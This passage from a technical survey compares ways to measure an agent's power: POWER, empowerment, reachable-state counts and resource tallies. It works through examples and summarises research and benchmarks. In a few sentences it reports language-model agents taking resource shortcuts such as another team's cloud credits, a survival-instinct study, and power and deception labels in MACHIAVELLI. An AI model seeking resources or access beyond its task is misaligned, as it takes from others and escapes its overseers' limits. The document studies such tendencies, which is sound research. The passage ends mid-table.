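Here H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows the action.

Suppose a stiff door in the agent's building opens half the time when the agent pushes it, and never opens by itself. If the agent pushes half the time and waits otherwise, the door opens a quarter of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Once the action is known, the entropy is 1 bit if the agent pushed and zero if it waited, which averages 0.5 bits. The mutual information between action and outcome is the difference, 0.31 bits.

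This mutual information depends on how often the agent pushes. An agent that always pushes conveys no information, because its action never varies. Pushing two-fifths of the time gives the most, 0.32 bits. The maximum over all ways of choosing the actions is called the channel capacity, which engineers use to describe how much information a sender can get through a noisy line. Empowerment treats the world as such a line, with the agent's actions going in and its future state coming out.

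### Empowerment as a count of states

The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to the state it is in afterwards:

Emp(s, n) = max over p(a1, …, an) of I(A1, …, An; Sn)

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) measures the outcome by what the agent can later perceive with its sensors, so influence that the agent cannot observe does not count. In an MDP whose state the agent can see, this is the same as measuring the outcome by the state. The probabilities p are used only to score the state, and the agent need not choose its actions with those probabilities. The paper compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell". An agent that never uses its options therefore has the same empowerment as one that always does.

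In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The actions determine the final state, so H(S | A) is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. With k reachable states, this entropy is at most log2 k. The agent achieves this maximum by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

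In the row of five cells from the previous section, one-step empowerment is log2 3, or 1.58 bits, in the middle and 1 bit at either end. With four or more steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is 2.32 bits in all five, whereas POWER is still highest in the middle cell for any discount factor below 1.

The choice of n also determines which objects affect the score. Klyubin and colleagues observe that empowerment grows slowly with n in a uniform grid, but jumps once the horizon is long enough to include something the agent can manipulate. If n is smaller than the number of steps to the locked door, the score will leave out most of what the agent gains by picking up the key.

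Empowerment also inherits the count's sensitivity to trivial features: access to the panel of ten light switches is worth up to 10 bits.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

If actions have uncertain outcomes, counting states is not enough, and one has to search for the best action probabilities. The standard method for small worlds is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe for this purpose. It needs the outcome probabilities for every action sequence, and works like this:

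1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate the overall distribution of outcomes that results.
3. For each sequence, calculate d, the average over its outcomes of log2 of the ratio between the outcome's probability under that sequence and its overall probability. A high d means that the sequence has distinctive outcomes.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2^d, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
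5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

With the stiff door, the first pass gives a d of 0.21 for pushing and 0.42 for waiting. The update therefore lowers the probability of pushing from 0.5 to 0.46, and the estimate rises from 0.311 to 0.317 bits. Further passes bring the probability of pushing to 0.4 and the estimate to 0.322 bits. At that point d is the same for both actions, so changing how often the agent uses each one can't raise the estimate further.

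The number of action sequences limits this method. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps. Larger worlds require neural estimators, which learn an approximation from samples.

### Fixed sequences and reactive policies

The original definition is open-loop, meaning the agent commits to all n actions in advance. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what has happened so far. In a deterministic world, both versions give the same count of final states. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most other worlds too, but experiments with noise have shown large differences.

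Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained agents in gridworlds where a random push followed every step. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, agents using fixed sequences of 25 actions achieved the equivalent of 4.7 distinguishable final states, while agents that could react achieved 45.9. The gap was smaller in a 6-by-6 grid with six steps, where the figures were 2.7 and 5.8.

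Ignoring feedback can also change which states score highest. Gregor and colleagues built a world with a safe corridor and an open square. On half of the square's cells, only left and right were safe moves, and on the other half, only up and down were. A wrong move sent the agent to a trap that it would rarely escape. Moves sometimes failed, so an agent following a fixed sequence soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. The exact open-loop empowerment was low throughout the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximizing it would have stayed in the corridor. An agent that observed where it was learned to cross the square safely.

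Closed-loop empowerment is the right version to compare with POWER, because POWER assumes an optimal policy, which can react to every state. Researchers usually define closed-loop empowerment through directed information, a variant of mutual information that counts the influence of actions on later states but not the influence of states on later actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this definition to Philippe Capdepuy and adopts it as the more general one.

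### Potential and effective empowerment

So far, empowerment has meant the most information that the agent's choices could carry. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of learned skills actually carries. A skill is a policy that the agent selects by a code Z and then follows, reacting to states along the way. Effective empowerment is high if different codes lead to clearly different final states, and zero if training has produced ten codes that all send the agent to the same corner.

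Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. A hiker who maximizes potential empowerment climbs to a peak where many trails start and stays there, while one who maximizes effective empowerment takes a different trail down for each code. Most methods that train agents to discover skills maximize effective empowerment, even when researchers describe them as maximizing empowerment.

Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, but a low value may mean only that the agent has not learned the available skills in training. The same ambiguity arises when POWER is calculated from an agent's actual policies instead of optimal ones. Part of the shortfall can also come from the codes. An agent with two equally likely codes, one for pushing the stiff door and one for waiting, gets 0.311 bits and cannot reach 0.322. Ji and colleagues prove that a continuous code removes this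 loss. For example, if the code is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can push whenever it is below 0.4.

### Turner and colleagues' objections

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can mismeasure an agent's control over its future. One objection is that it requires an arbitrary horizon n and ignores the agent's discount factor. Empowerment may also never converge as n grows.

In an environment with a hallway between two closets, an agent in the hallway must step into one of the closets, and an agent in a closet must step back. After an odd number of steps from the hallway, the agent can be in either closet, so the hallway's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, the agent is always back in the hallway, so the empowerment is 0. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as the number of steps grows, whereas POWER converges as γ approaches 1. With independent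 uniform rewards, the hallway's POWER follows the same formula as the half-loop state's and approaches 7/12.

Their other objection is that empowerment doesn't account for what happens along the way. Suppose the agent chooses one of two front rooms and must then go on to one of two back rooms, where it stays. In one building, each front room leads to its own back room. In another, each front room leads to both. At every horizon, the agent can be in two places, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings. But in the second building, it can always visit the front room it likes best and still end up in the back room it likes best, whereas in the first those two rooms may not connect. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is therefore 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

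Ji and colleagues use a version of empowerment that avoids the objection about the horizon. They stop the agent at a random time, with probability 1 − γ at each step, rather than after n steps, and measure how much information the skill carries about the state where the agent stopped. In the hallway, this gives γ/(1 + γ) bits, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1, without alternating. This version doesn't help with the two buildings, which both get γ bits because it still uses only one state from each run.

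Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment could handle their examples, perhaps one that measures the capacity between the agent's actions and its whole trajectory of states. The first building has two possible trajectories, for a capacity of 1 bit, and the second has four, for a capacity of 2 bits. Turner and colleagues still prefer POWER for MDPs because it builds on optimal value.

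Researchers have since developed versions of this kind. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) extends empowerment to reactive policies and whole trajectories. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a similar version, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of trajectories the agent can produce. By contrast, the agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) is rewarded for variety in its trajectories for its own sake, so it could be drawn to a room where it would move at random whatever action it chose. Empowerment doesn't count such randomness, because the agent's choices don't control it.

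### The radius of the reachable futures

Researchers had long observed that empowerment is high in central places, such as the middle of a room. Ji and colleagues prove a precise version of this. Each policy the agent could follow from a state s gives a probability distribution p over the states where it might stop. Together these distributions form the set of reachable futures. To measure how far apart they are, Ji and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

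D(p ‖ q) = the sum over s of p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

This measures how badly a forecast q does when the outcomes actually follow p, and it is 0 only if the two are equal. Their theorem is that

Emp(s) = min over q of max over reachable p of D(p ‖ q)

The center of the set is the single forecast with the smallest worst-case error across all the actions the agent might choose. That error is the set's information radius, and it equals the agent's empowerment.

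The stiff door is a small example of this. The best forecast is that the door will open with probability 0.2. This forecast is off by 0.322 bits whether the agent pushes or waits, and any other forecast is further off for one of the two actions. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm ended with this same value of d for both actions. In general, every skill that an optimal agent uses lies at the maximum distance from the center.

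A related result explains why doorways score highly. Suppose someone wants the agent to stop in a particular state, and restarts it from s until it does. Empowerment is the expected reduction in the logarithm of the number of tries if the agent always uses the right skill instead of picking one at random. If four skills each lead reliably to a different room, a random choice needs four tries on average and the right skill needs one, so empowerment is log2 4, or 2 bits. At a doorway between two regions, choosing the right skill greatly reduces the number of tries.

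### Experiments with a key and a doorway

Ji and colleagues tested these ideas in small gridworlds. For each starting state, they drew hundreds of random reward functions and found the best behavior for each. They treated these behaviors as candidate skills and used Blahut–Arimoto to calculate how often to use each one. Because random draws can miss some skills, this gives a lower bound on potential empowerment. To map POWER, Harris also started with optimal behavior for random rewards, but averaged the values instead of measuring how easily the behaviors could be told apart.

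In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained an agent by Q-learning in a five-by-five grid, using each state's empowerment as the reward, with γ = 0.99. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway. At the top was a key, which it could pick up or put down there, and which it needed to enter the regions on either side. The trained agent walked to the top, took the key and returned to the middle of the grid. The middle cell had the highest empowerment only when the agent was holding the key.

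The experiment shows that empowerment includes the value of a tool before the agent has used it, as a measure of power should. The experiment doesn't show instrumental behavior, because the researchers rewarded the agent for empowerment itself. An agent with some other goal might not have picked up the key.

Another experiment used an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one opening. At γ = 0.5, the opening had high empowerment when it was in the middle of the wall, but when it was in a corner, the highest values were in the middle of each side. At γ = 0.95, the highest values were at the opening wherever it was. As with POWER in Harris's maze, the discount factor changed which places had the highest values.

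### A lower bound on reward

Salge and colleagues' AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that seeking empowerment produces behavior useful for many goals. Ji and colleagues prove a limited version of it for worlds with finitely many states.

They imagine an agent that learns a set of skills, then receives a reward function and picks its best skill for that function. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states. This prior treats all states alike. Because the variance scales with the number of states, splitting every state in two doesn't change the distribution of a skill's expected reward, provided each skill divides its time equally between the halves.

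Let J(s) be the expected reward in the state where the agent stops, if it uses the best skill for each reward function, averaged over reward functions. An agent with only one skill has a J of 0, because rewards average 0. So J measures what the agent gains by having a choice. The theorem is that

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S) / (c × √(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I(Z; S) is the information, in nats, that the skills carry about the stopping state. One bit is 0.69 nats, so an agent with one bit of empowerment can expect a J of at least about 0.34.

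In the proof, if skills carry much information, their distributions over stopping states must differ a lot from the average over all skills. Some skill will then probably do much better than average when the rewards arrive.

The bound can be well below the true value. An agent that can move to either of two states with certainty and stay there has one bit of empowerment, if we ignore the time before it arrives. Its J is the expected maximum of two draws with variance 2, which is 0.80. Ji and colleagues found that the bound tightens as the agent's control becomes more reliable and loosens as the number of distinct skills grows.

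J differs from POWER mainly because the agent must choose from skills it already has, while POWER assumes it follows an optimal policy for each reward function. If the skills include all those optimal policies, J equals γ times POWER under the same Gaussian prior; otherwise, J is at most that large. The theorem therefore also gives a lower bound on POWER with this prior, but not with the uniform rewards that most experiments use.

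### Why more empowerment may not mean more reward

A lower bound does not determine which of two states has the higher J. Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets but hits the one it aims at only 77% of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to land on either of the other two. The two-target state has more empowerment (1 bit, compared with 0.57), but the three-target state has the higher J because the best of three rewards tends to be larger than the best of two.

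The example depends on the prior's variance, which is 2 for the two targets and 3 for the three targets, so the rewards at stake are larger in the second case. With equal variances, the two-target state is slightly ahead on J too. But if the example is changed so that the agent hits its chosen target 80% of the time, the three-target state has the higher J even with equal variances.

| | Two targets, 100% accurate | Three targets, 77% accurate | Three targets, 80% accurate |
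|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| J, variance equal to number of targets | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| J, variance 1 throughout | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

At 80%, POWER with uniform rewards is also higher for the three-target state, at 0.675 versus 0.667. Unreliable control lowers empowerment more than it lowers J or POWER.

In continuous worlds, an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when its choice of skill barely affects its reward. Suppose the agent has K skills, each of which takes it in one step to a different point inside a ball of radius ε, where it stays. The agent's final position shows which skill it used, unless it stopped before moving, so its empowerment is γ log K, which grows without limit as K increases. But if moving a distance x changes the reward by at most x, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε, because any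 two points in the ball are at most 2ε apart.

With 1,024 points inside a ball of radius one millimeter and γ = 0.9, the agent has 9 bits of empowerment. If rewards change by at most 1 per meter, the agent gains at most 0.0018 by choosing the best skill. Shrinking the ball and adding points brings this gain as close to zero as one likes while empowerment keeps rising.

This does not contradict the lower bound for finite worlds, because the even-handed prior gives neighboring points unrelated rewards. One point might be excellent and the next terrible, so precise control would be valuable, whereas with smooth rewards it is nearly worthless. POWER would also overvalue precise control if an experimenter divided the ball into tiny cells and drew a separate reward for each, but choosing a smoother prior would correct this. Empowerment has no prior to change, so the experimenter has to decide instead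 how finely to distinguish states.

An uneven prior over rewards can make empowerment irrelevant even in a finite world. Suppose the agent can go to any of K rooms, but all the rooms give the same reward, and only the size of that reward is uncertain. The agent still has γ log K of empowerment, yet it gains nothing by choosing a room. Ji and colleagues show that, in general, the lower bound shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance that the prior gives to any combination of rewards. If some combination never varies, the bound is zero, and the agent's skills may differ only in ways that don't affect its reward.

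Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a robot decides how much power a person has. The person has four possible goals and three steps to act. The robot can make all four goals reachable and lock a board of seven switches, or it can unlock the switches and block the goals. With the switches unlocked, the person can flip one or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the goals reachable, there are only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits, since the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore unlock the switches and block all four goals.

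Measuring only the final state would lead to the same choice, by 6 bits to 2.32, but measuring whole trajectories widens the gap here. POWER favors the open goals only if its prior reflects that nobody cares about the switches, and it could fail too if the prior gave every arrangement of the switches its own reward.

### Agreement in random environments

These counterexamples show that empowerment and power can differ, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide some evidence from 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the agent had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities. The researchers calculated each state's empowerment and a second score, which rises with the agent's best chance of reaching each outcome, averaged over the five outcomes. This score ranks states in the same order as POWER if exactly one outcome carries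 a reward and all five are equally likely to be the rewarded one.

Within an environment, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between empowerment and power averaged 0.58, which means that they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. An experimenter who used empowerment to decide which of two states gave an agent more power would therefore have been wrong about 21% of the time, even though the environments favored agreement. Every outcome was one of the goals, so the agent had no influence over things that didn't matter.

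## When can a tally of resources stand in for power?

Many experimenters do without reward priors and channel capacities and simply count what the agent has. A resource tally is a direct count of things held, such as items, money, tools, computing time or access rights. In games it often includes achievements that unlock further actions, such as making a first pickaxe. With several kinds of resource, the tally is usually a weighted sum:

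T(s) = the sum over i of w_i × n_i(s)

Here n_i(s) is the amount of resource i in state s, and w_i is its weight, often 1 or a price.

Tallies are popular because they are easy to compute and understand. A program can read an inventory or a bank balance at every step without estimating an optimal value, and anyone can understand "12 wood, 1 pickaxe". But a tally doesn't show what the resources are good for.

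### What makes a resource worth counting

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the universe as a set of regions, where the resources an agent assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused, but they have positive value only if the best strategy it could hope for includes an action it cannot take without them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, but can take resources from it without a lasting loss and use them to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region.

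The theorem concerns one utility function at a time, whereas POWER averages over many. A tally of resources therefore rises with POWER only if the resource helps with many outcomes and having more of it makes more outcomes achievable. If POWER is calculated from the agent's actual policies, the agent must also be able to use the resource.

Suppose the agent in the building stands in a lobby, one step from several locked rooms, each with its own key. It can stay in any room it can enter. The lobby and the rooms have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. With k different keys, the agent can choose the best of k + 1 places, so its POWER is (k + 1)/(k + 2). That gives 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 for zero, one, two and three keys, so POWER rises with the tally. An agent that has never learned what keys do stays in the lobby and gets 0.50 on average, however many keys it carries.

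### Where the tally and POWER come apart

Three copies of one key give a tally of 3 and a POWER of 0.67, while two different keys give a tally of 2 and a POWER of 0.75. So an agent that hoards copies gets the higher tally but has less power. This assumes that rewards depend only on the room. If the prior drew a separate reward for every possible inventory, and the agent could throw keys away, each spare copy would add reachable goals and raise POWER too.

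An agent can have more of a useful resource than it can use. In the Bit Universe, an example from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent can burn a bit in one region for a unit of energy and use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it has ten bits to burn in a region it doesn't care about, and there are three 0s in the regions it does care about. The first three units of energy each turn a 0 into a 1, and the other seven have no use. Burning the seven extra bits does no harm either, so an optimal agent may end with any number of spare units from zero to seven.

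Computing time has a similar limit. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models carry out AI research, results typically stopped improving after about nine hours. The agents then spent much of their extra time on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments. A more capable agent might have made use of that time, so the point at which more of a resource stops helping depends partly on the agent.

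The value of a resource can also jump at a threshold. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models on a grid where they gathered energy, died if they ran out, and could use 150 units to reproduce. The 150th unit makes reproduction possible, while the 141st only lets an agent stand still for one more step, but a tally counts each as 1.

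An agent can have power without holding any items. In Harris's mazes, the agent carries nothing, so any tally is 0 in every cell, even though junctions have more POWER than dead ends. Staying alive also adds nothing to an inventory, but Tarsney notes that it is useful for almost any final goal.

A tally of achievements also never falls, so it can be high even for an agent that has died and has no options left. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Each of 22 achievements earned a reward of 1 the first time, and gaining or losing health added or subtracted 0.1. Of 10,000 episodes, 69% ended with the agent walking into lava. The share was 78% in episodes where it had collected a diamond, one of the hardest achievements, and 64% in the others. Few rewards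 remained once it had a diamond, and death by lava carried no penalty, whereas losing health did. *CrafterDojo* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an expert agent trained without a penalty for dying, which ended its episodes early once it had no achievements left to unlock.

Finally, collecting the resource may itself be the agent's goal, as it was for the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. A high tally is therefore not evidence of instrumental behavior.

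### How benchmarks have built tallies

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, introduced in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023), was an early attempt to measure kinds of power that a tally of items would miss. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes, in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Pan and colleagues had a language model label the scenes for economic, social and physical power, and for harms such as deception, after finding that it was more accurate than human annotators. They then compared the totals along an agent's path with those of an agent that chose at random. An agent trained to collect the games' rewards was less averse to power than the random one, and simple interventions, such as instructions to behave ethically, improved its behavior.

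MACHIAVELLI's labels depend on how a scene reads, which may not match what the player can do afterward. A player who becomes a duke could score for social power even if the title changes none of the later choices. Each game's branches are already written, so an experimenter could check a sample of labels by counting the endings still reachable from each scene.

Recent economic simulations use prices as weights. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a vending machine and adds up the model's cash, the cash still in the machine and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to 20 machines over 180 simulated days, and counts cash plus unexpired stock at cost. Buying stock therefore leaves the tally unchanged on the day, even if nobody will ever want the stock. Hoarding lowers the tally later, because a thousand spare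 units cost 30 yuan a day in warehouse rent and stop counting when they expire. *RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, reduces the value of stock steadily over its shelf life. An item that cost 2 and keeps for 30 days still counts as 2 on day 29 in *AutoVend*, but as only 0.07 in *RetailBench*. The *RetailBench* figure is probably closer to what the item is still worth to the agent.

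Cash alone is a poorer guide to power. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models run a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and their score is the cash they have at the end. Research and advertising reduce cash at once and pay off later, so an agent that is building up its company can look as if it is losing power. Cash can also make an agent look powerful after it has lost its source of income. Claude Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early, built up cash and became more passive, then dropped to zero customers partway through.

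The *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025), based on a factory-building game, keeps two tallies. The production score adds up the value of everything the agent has made, with items counting for more if they take more steps to make. Milestones count the first time the agent makes each kind of item or researches each technology. The production score rises each time the agent makes another copy of the same part, and it includes parts the agent has already used up. Milestones leave out repetition, so they seem closer to a count of what the agent can do.

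Access rights are harder to value, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) records only whether an agent took them. The study gave ten models seven office tasks with shortcuts, such as taking another team's cloud credits or submitting a job from an account with a higher quota. A program checked the files and accounts afterwards, so the score did not depend on the agent's own report. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5% if it didn't, so they were not simply taking whatever was available. But these gains served the task, and an experimenter studying instrumental behavior also has to separate what a task needs from any surplus.

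A tally also reflects an agent's skill at gathering resources. Masumori and Ikegami's models gathered two to three times as much energy when their surroundings were described with coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. The change of format made the models better at finding energy, and there is no reason to think it made them more inclined to seek it. A difference between two models' tallies can likewise come from skill instead of a stronger tendency to seek resources.

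### Weighting by marginal value

A resource's price is what a market or game designer charges for it, which may differ from what the resource adds to POWER. To measure that contribution, an experimenter can estimate the tally's weights from optimal values.

The first method is regression. The experimenter samples states with different holdings and estimates the POWER of each from random reward functions, as Harris did for grid cells. The experimenter then uses least squares to find the weights that best predict POWER from the resource counts. For the lobby with zero to three keys, the fitted weight is 0.098 per key. The true gains are 0.167 for the first key, 0.083 for the second and 0.050 for the third, so a straight line is too low for the first key's gain and too high for the third's. A curve that flattens, such as the logarithm of one plus the count, would fit better. If some resources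 work only together, the regression needs an extra term for the combination.

Regression can also credit a resource with an advantage that has another cause. If agents with many keys tend to stand near the middle of the building, the weight on keys will include some of the value of the location. The second method avoids this by adding or removing one unit in simulation and leaving everything else the same:

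m_i(s) = POWER(s with one more unit of i) − POWER(s)

This marginal value depends on the state, so one has to average it over the states of interest or report how it varies.

Naderi and colleagues made edits of this kind in Crafter and recorded how the edits changed the predictions of the agent's value network, which estimates future reward. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, and in 96% of 3,483 states, the predicted value was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe present than with either or both removed. In 82% of states, seeing water added most to the predicted value when health and water reserves were both low. A tally with fixed weights for diamonds and water could not reproduce these results.

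They also swapped inventories between early and late moments of the same episode. The late inventory, which usually held more, lowered the predicted value at both moments in 89% of 10,000 episodes, probably because each achievement is rewarded only once and a full inventory suggests that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. Someone who used this network to weight the resources in a tally would conclude that tools make an agent weaker. The network estimates value for one reward function and for the policy the agent has learned, so its predictions do not measure POWER. Some swaps also create situations that the agent rarely or never met in training, where the predictions may be unreliable. Editing the simulator's state and planning again from there is safer, where feasible.

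Estimating the weights takes as much work per state as estimating POWER, but the experimenter needs to do it only for a sample of states. The weighted tally can then score millions of steps with little computation. Before relying on it, the experimenter should check that it ranks a fresh sample of states in the same order as POWER does.

### Reading a tally from a latent space

A game's program stores the number of logs the agent holds, but an experimenter working in a latent space has to extract that number from a vector. Some world models have a decoder, a network that turns a latent vector back into an image or another observation. If the inventory appears on the screen, the experimenter can decode the vector and read the number from the image.

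Otherwise, one can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the count from the vector. A linear probe has the form

predicted count = w · z + b

where z is the latent vector, and w and b are fitted to pairs of vectors and true counts from the simulator. The world model stays frozen during the fitting. The usual measure of accuracy is R² on data held back from the fitting. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one.

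Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Probes recovered the Breakout score, a kind of tally, from both models with an R² of almost exactly 1. A probe on the raw pixels did equally well, because the score is on the screen. For the ball's horizontal position, R² was 0.85 and 0.81 from the models' latent vectors but −1.31 from the pixels. Probes on a random model or on shuffled labels failed for both quantities, as expected.

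An experimenter who wants the agent's current tally can use a probe even if the pixels would give the same count. But when the agent plans, the states it imagines have no screen to check against. To test the probe on those states, the experimenter can let the world model predict ten steps ahead, carry out the same ten actions in the simulator and compare the counts. Inventories also tend to grow during an episode, so the probe may be detecting elapsed time rather than resources. Testing it just after the agent has spent its wood would reveal this. If a single vector isn't enough, the probe can use several in a row, as *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) did with three.

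A probe may find information that the world model does not use. Zhang tested whether one model used it by shifting the model's internal vectors along the direction the probe had found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, but large shifts in an arbitrary direction might do the same. For a resource, a more specific test is to shift a vector from "no stone" to "one stone" and check whether the model now predicts that the agent can make a stone pickaxe.

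The agent may still plan badly with the resources it has. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four working versions of a world model on a task of pushing a block into place. Their probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) found that adding the probe's error to the world model's training loss can make features easier to read. This also changes the model under study, which may then represent resources it would otherwise have left out.

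### Forecasting resources with OneLife

A planner's tally of future resources is only as accurate as its forecasts of what it will hold. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tested such forecasts with OneLife, a system that learns the rules of Crafter from a single episode and writes them as short programs. Its states list the inventory, so one can count resources without a probe. The researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran every plan in both the learned model and the real game.

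| Task and measure | Plan | Learned model | Real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine stone (stone collected) | Make a pickaxe first | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Mine at once | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make swords (swords made) | Reuse one table | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | New table for each sword | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fight zombies (damage per second) | Make a sword first | 2.03 | 2.0 |
| | Fight at once | 1.67 | 1.0 |

The learned model ranked the plans correctly in all three tasks and got both resource counts exactly right, although some plans took more than 30 steps. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because guessing would rank all three pairs correctly one time in eight and the better plan won by a wide margin each time. In a separate test, OneLife gave the true next state the highest probability among 7 to 11 candidates only 18.7% of the time. It can apparently forecast a tally well without predicting the whole state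 well, perhaps because a few crafting rules determine the count, while zombies and cows move at random.

The sword task also shows why an accurate forecast is not enough. In Crafter, a second sword of the same kind doesn't earn another achievement or make the agent hit harder. A plan that makes four swords has twice the tally of a plan that makes two, but if the swords are all alike, the extra two add almost nothing to what the agent can do.

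## Where do the measures disagree in the same small environment?

Calculating all the measures by hand in one tiny environment is the easiest way to see how sharply they can disagree, and why.

### Destinations the agent can reach for certain

We start with a case where the measures agree. From a starting state, the agent must move to one of N destinations. It always reaches the one it chooses and then stays there. Leaving out the starting state, the reachable-state count is N, empowerment is log2 N bits, and POWER with independent uniform rewards is N/(N + 1). The horizon and the discount factor make no difference, because the first action determines where the agent stays.

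| Destinations (N) | Count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.64 | 0.990 |

The three measures rank these states identically, but their scales differ a lot. Going from 10 destinations to 100 adds 0.081 to POWER, slightly less than going from 2 to 3 adds.

Measures that rank states in the same order can still disagree about which of two agents was more powerful when their values are averaged over time. Suppose one agent spends half its time in a state with 2 destinations and half in a state with 100, while another is always in a state with 10. The first agent has the higher average count (51 against 10) and the higher average empowerment (3.82 bits against 3.32), but the second has the higher average POWER (0.909 against 0.828).

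*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) counts one state as at least as powerful as another if the first gives the agent every possible future that the second does. A future here means the discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Equivalently, the first state's optimal value is at least as high for every reward function. A measure that never falls when the agent gains options cannot reverse this order, though it may score the two states equally. Two such measures can therefore rank a pair of states in opposite orders only if each state offers a possible future that the other lacks.

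### Four hubs

Now suppose that the environment contains four starting states, or hubs. Each has its own end states, where the agent stays forever.

- Hub A leads with certainty to either of two end states.
- Hub B has three end states. The agent lands in the one it aims at with probability 0.8, and in each of the other two with probability 0.1.
- Hub C leads to one end state, which holds ten coins that buy nothing.
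- Hub D leads with certainty to any of four end states, but every goal values those four alike.

A and B are Ji and colleagues' two-target and three-target states, with B at 80% accuracy. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, except that D's four end states share a single draw. POWER is then the expected reward of the end state when the agent chooses optimally. It is 2/3 for A, where the agent picks the better of two end states, and 1/2 for both C, where the agent has no choice, and D, where its choice doesn't affect the reward.

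From B, the agent aims at the best of three end states, which has an expected reward of 3/4, and reaches it with probability 0.8. If it misses, it lands in one of the other two, whose expected rewards are 1/2 and 1/4, or 3/8 on average. POWER is therefore 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 3/8 = 0.675.

Empowerment is 1 bit for A, 0 bits for C and 2 bits for D. For B, aiming at the three end states equally often sends the most information. The end state then has an entropy of log2 3, or 1.585 bits. Knowing the aim still leaves 0.922 bits of uncertainty about the end state, so B's empowerment is the difference, 0.66 bits.

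For attainable utility, suppose the experimenter has listed two goals: to reach A's first end state and to reach B's first end state. We can set the value of each goal to the agent's best probability of achieving it. An agent at A can achieve the first goal with certainty but cannot achieve the second, so its average value is 0.5. The average is 0.4 at B and 0 at C and D.

| Hub | POWER | Count | Empowerment (bits) | Coins | Attainable utility, two goals |
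|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.675 | 3 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.500 | 1 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.0 |
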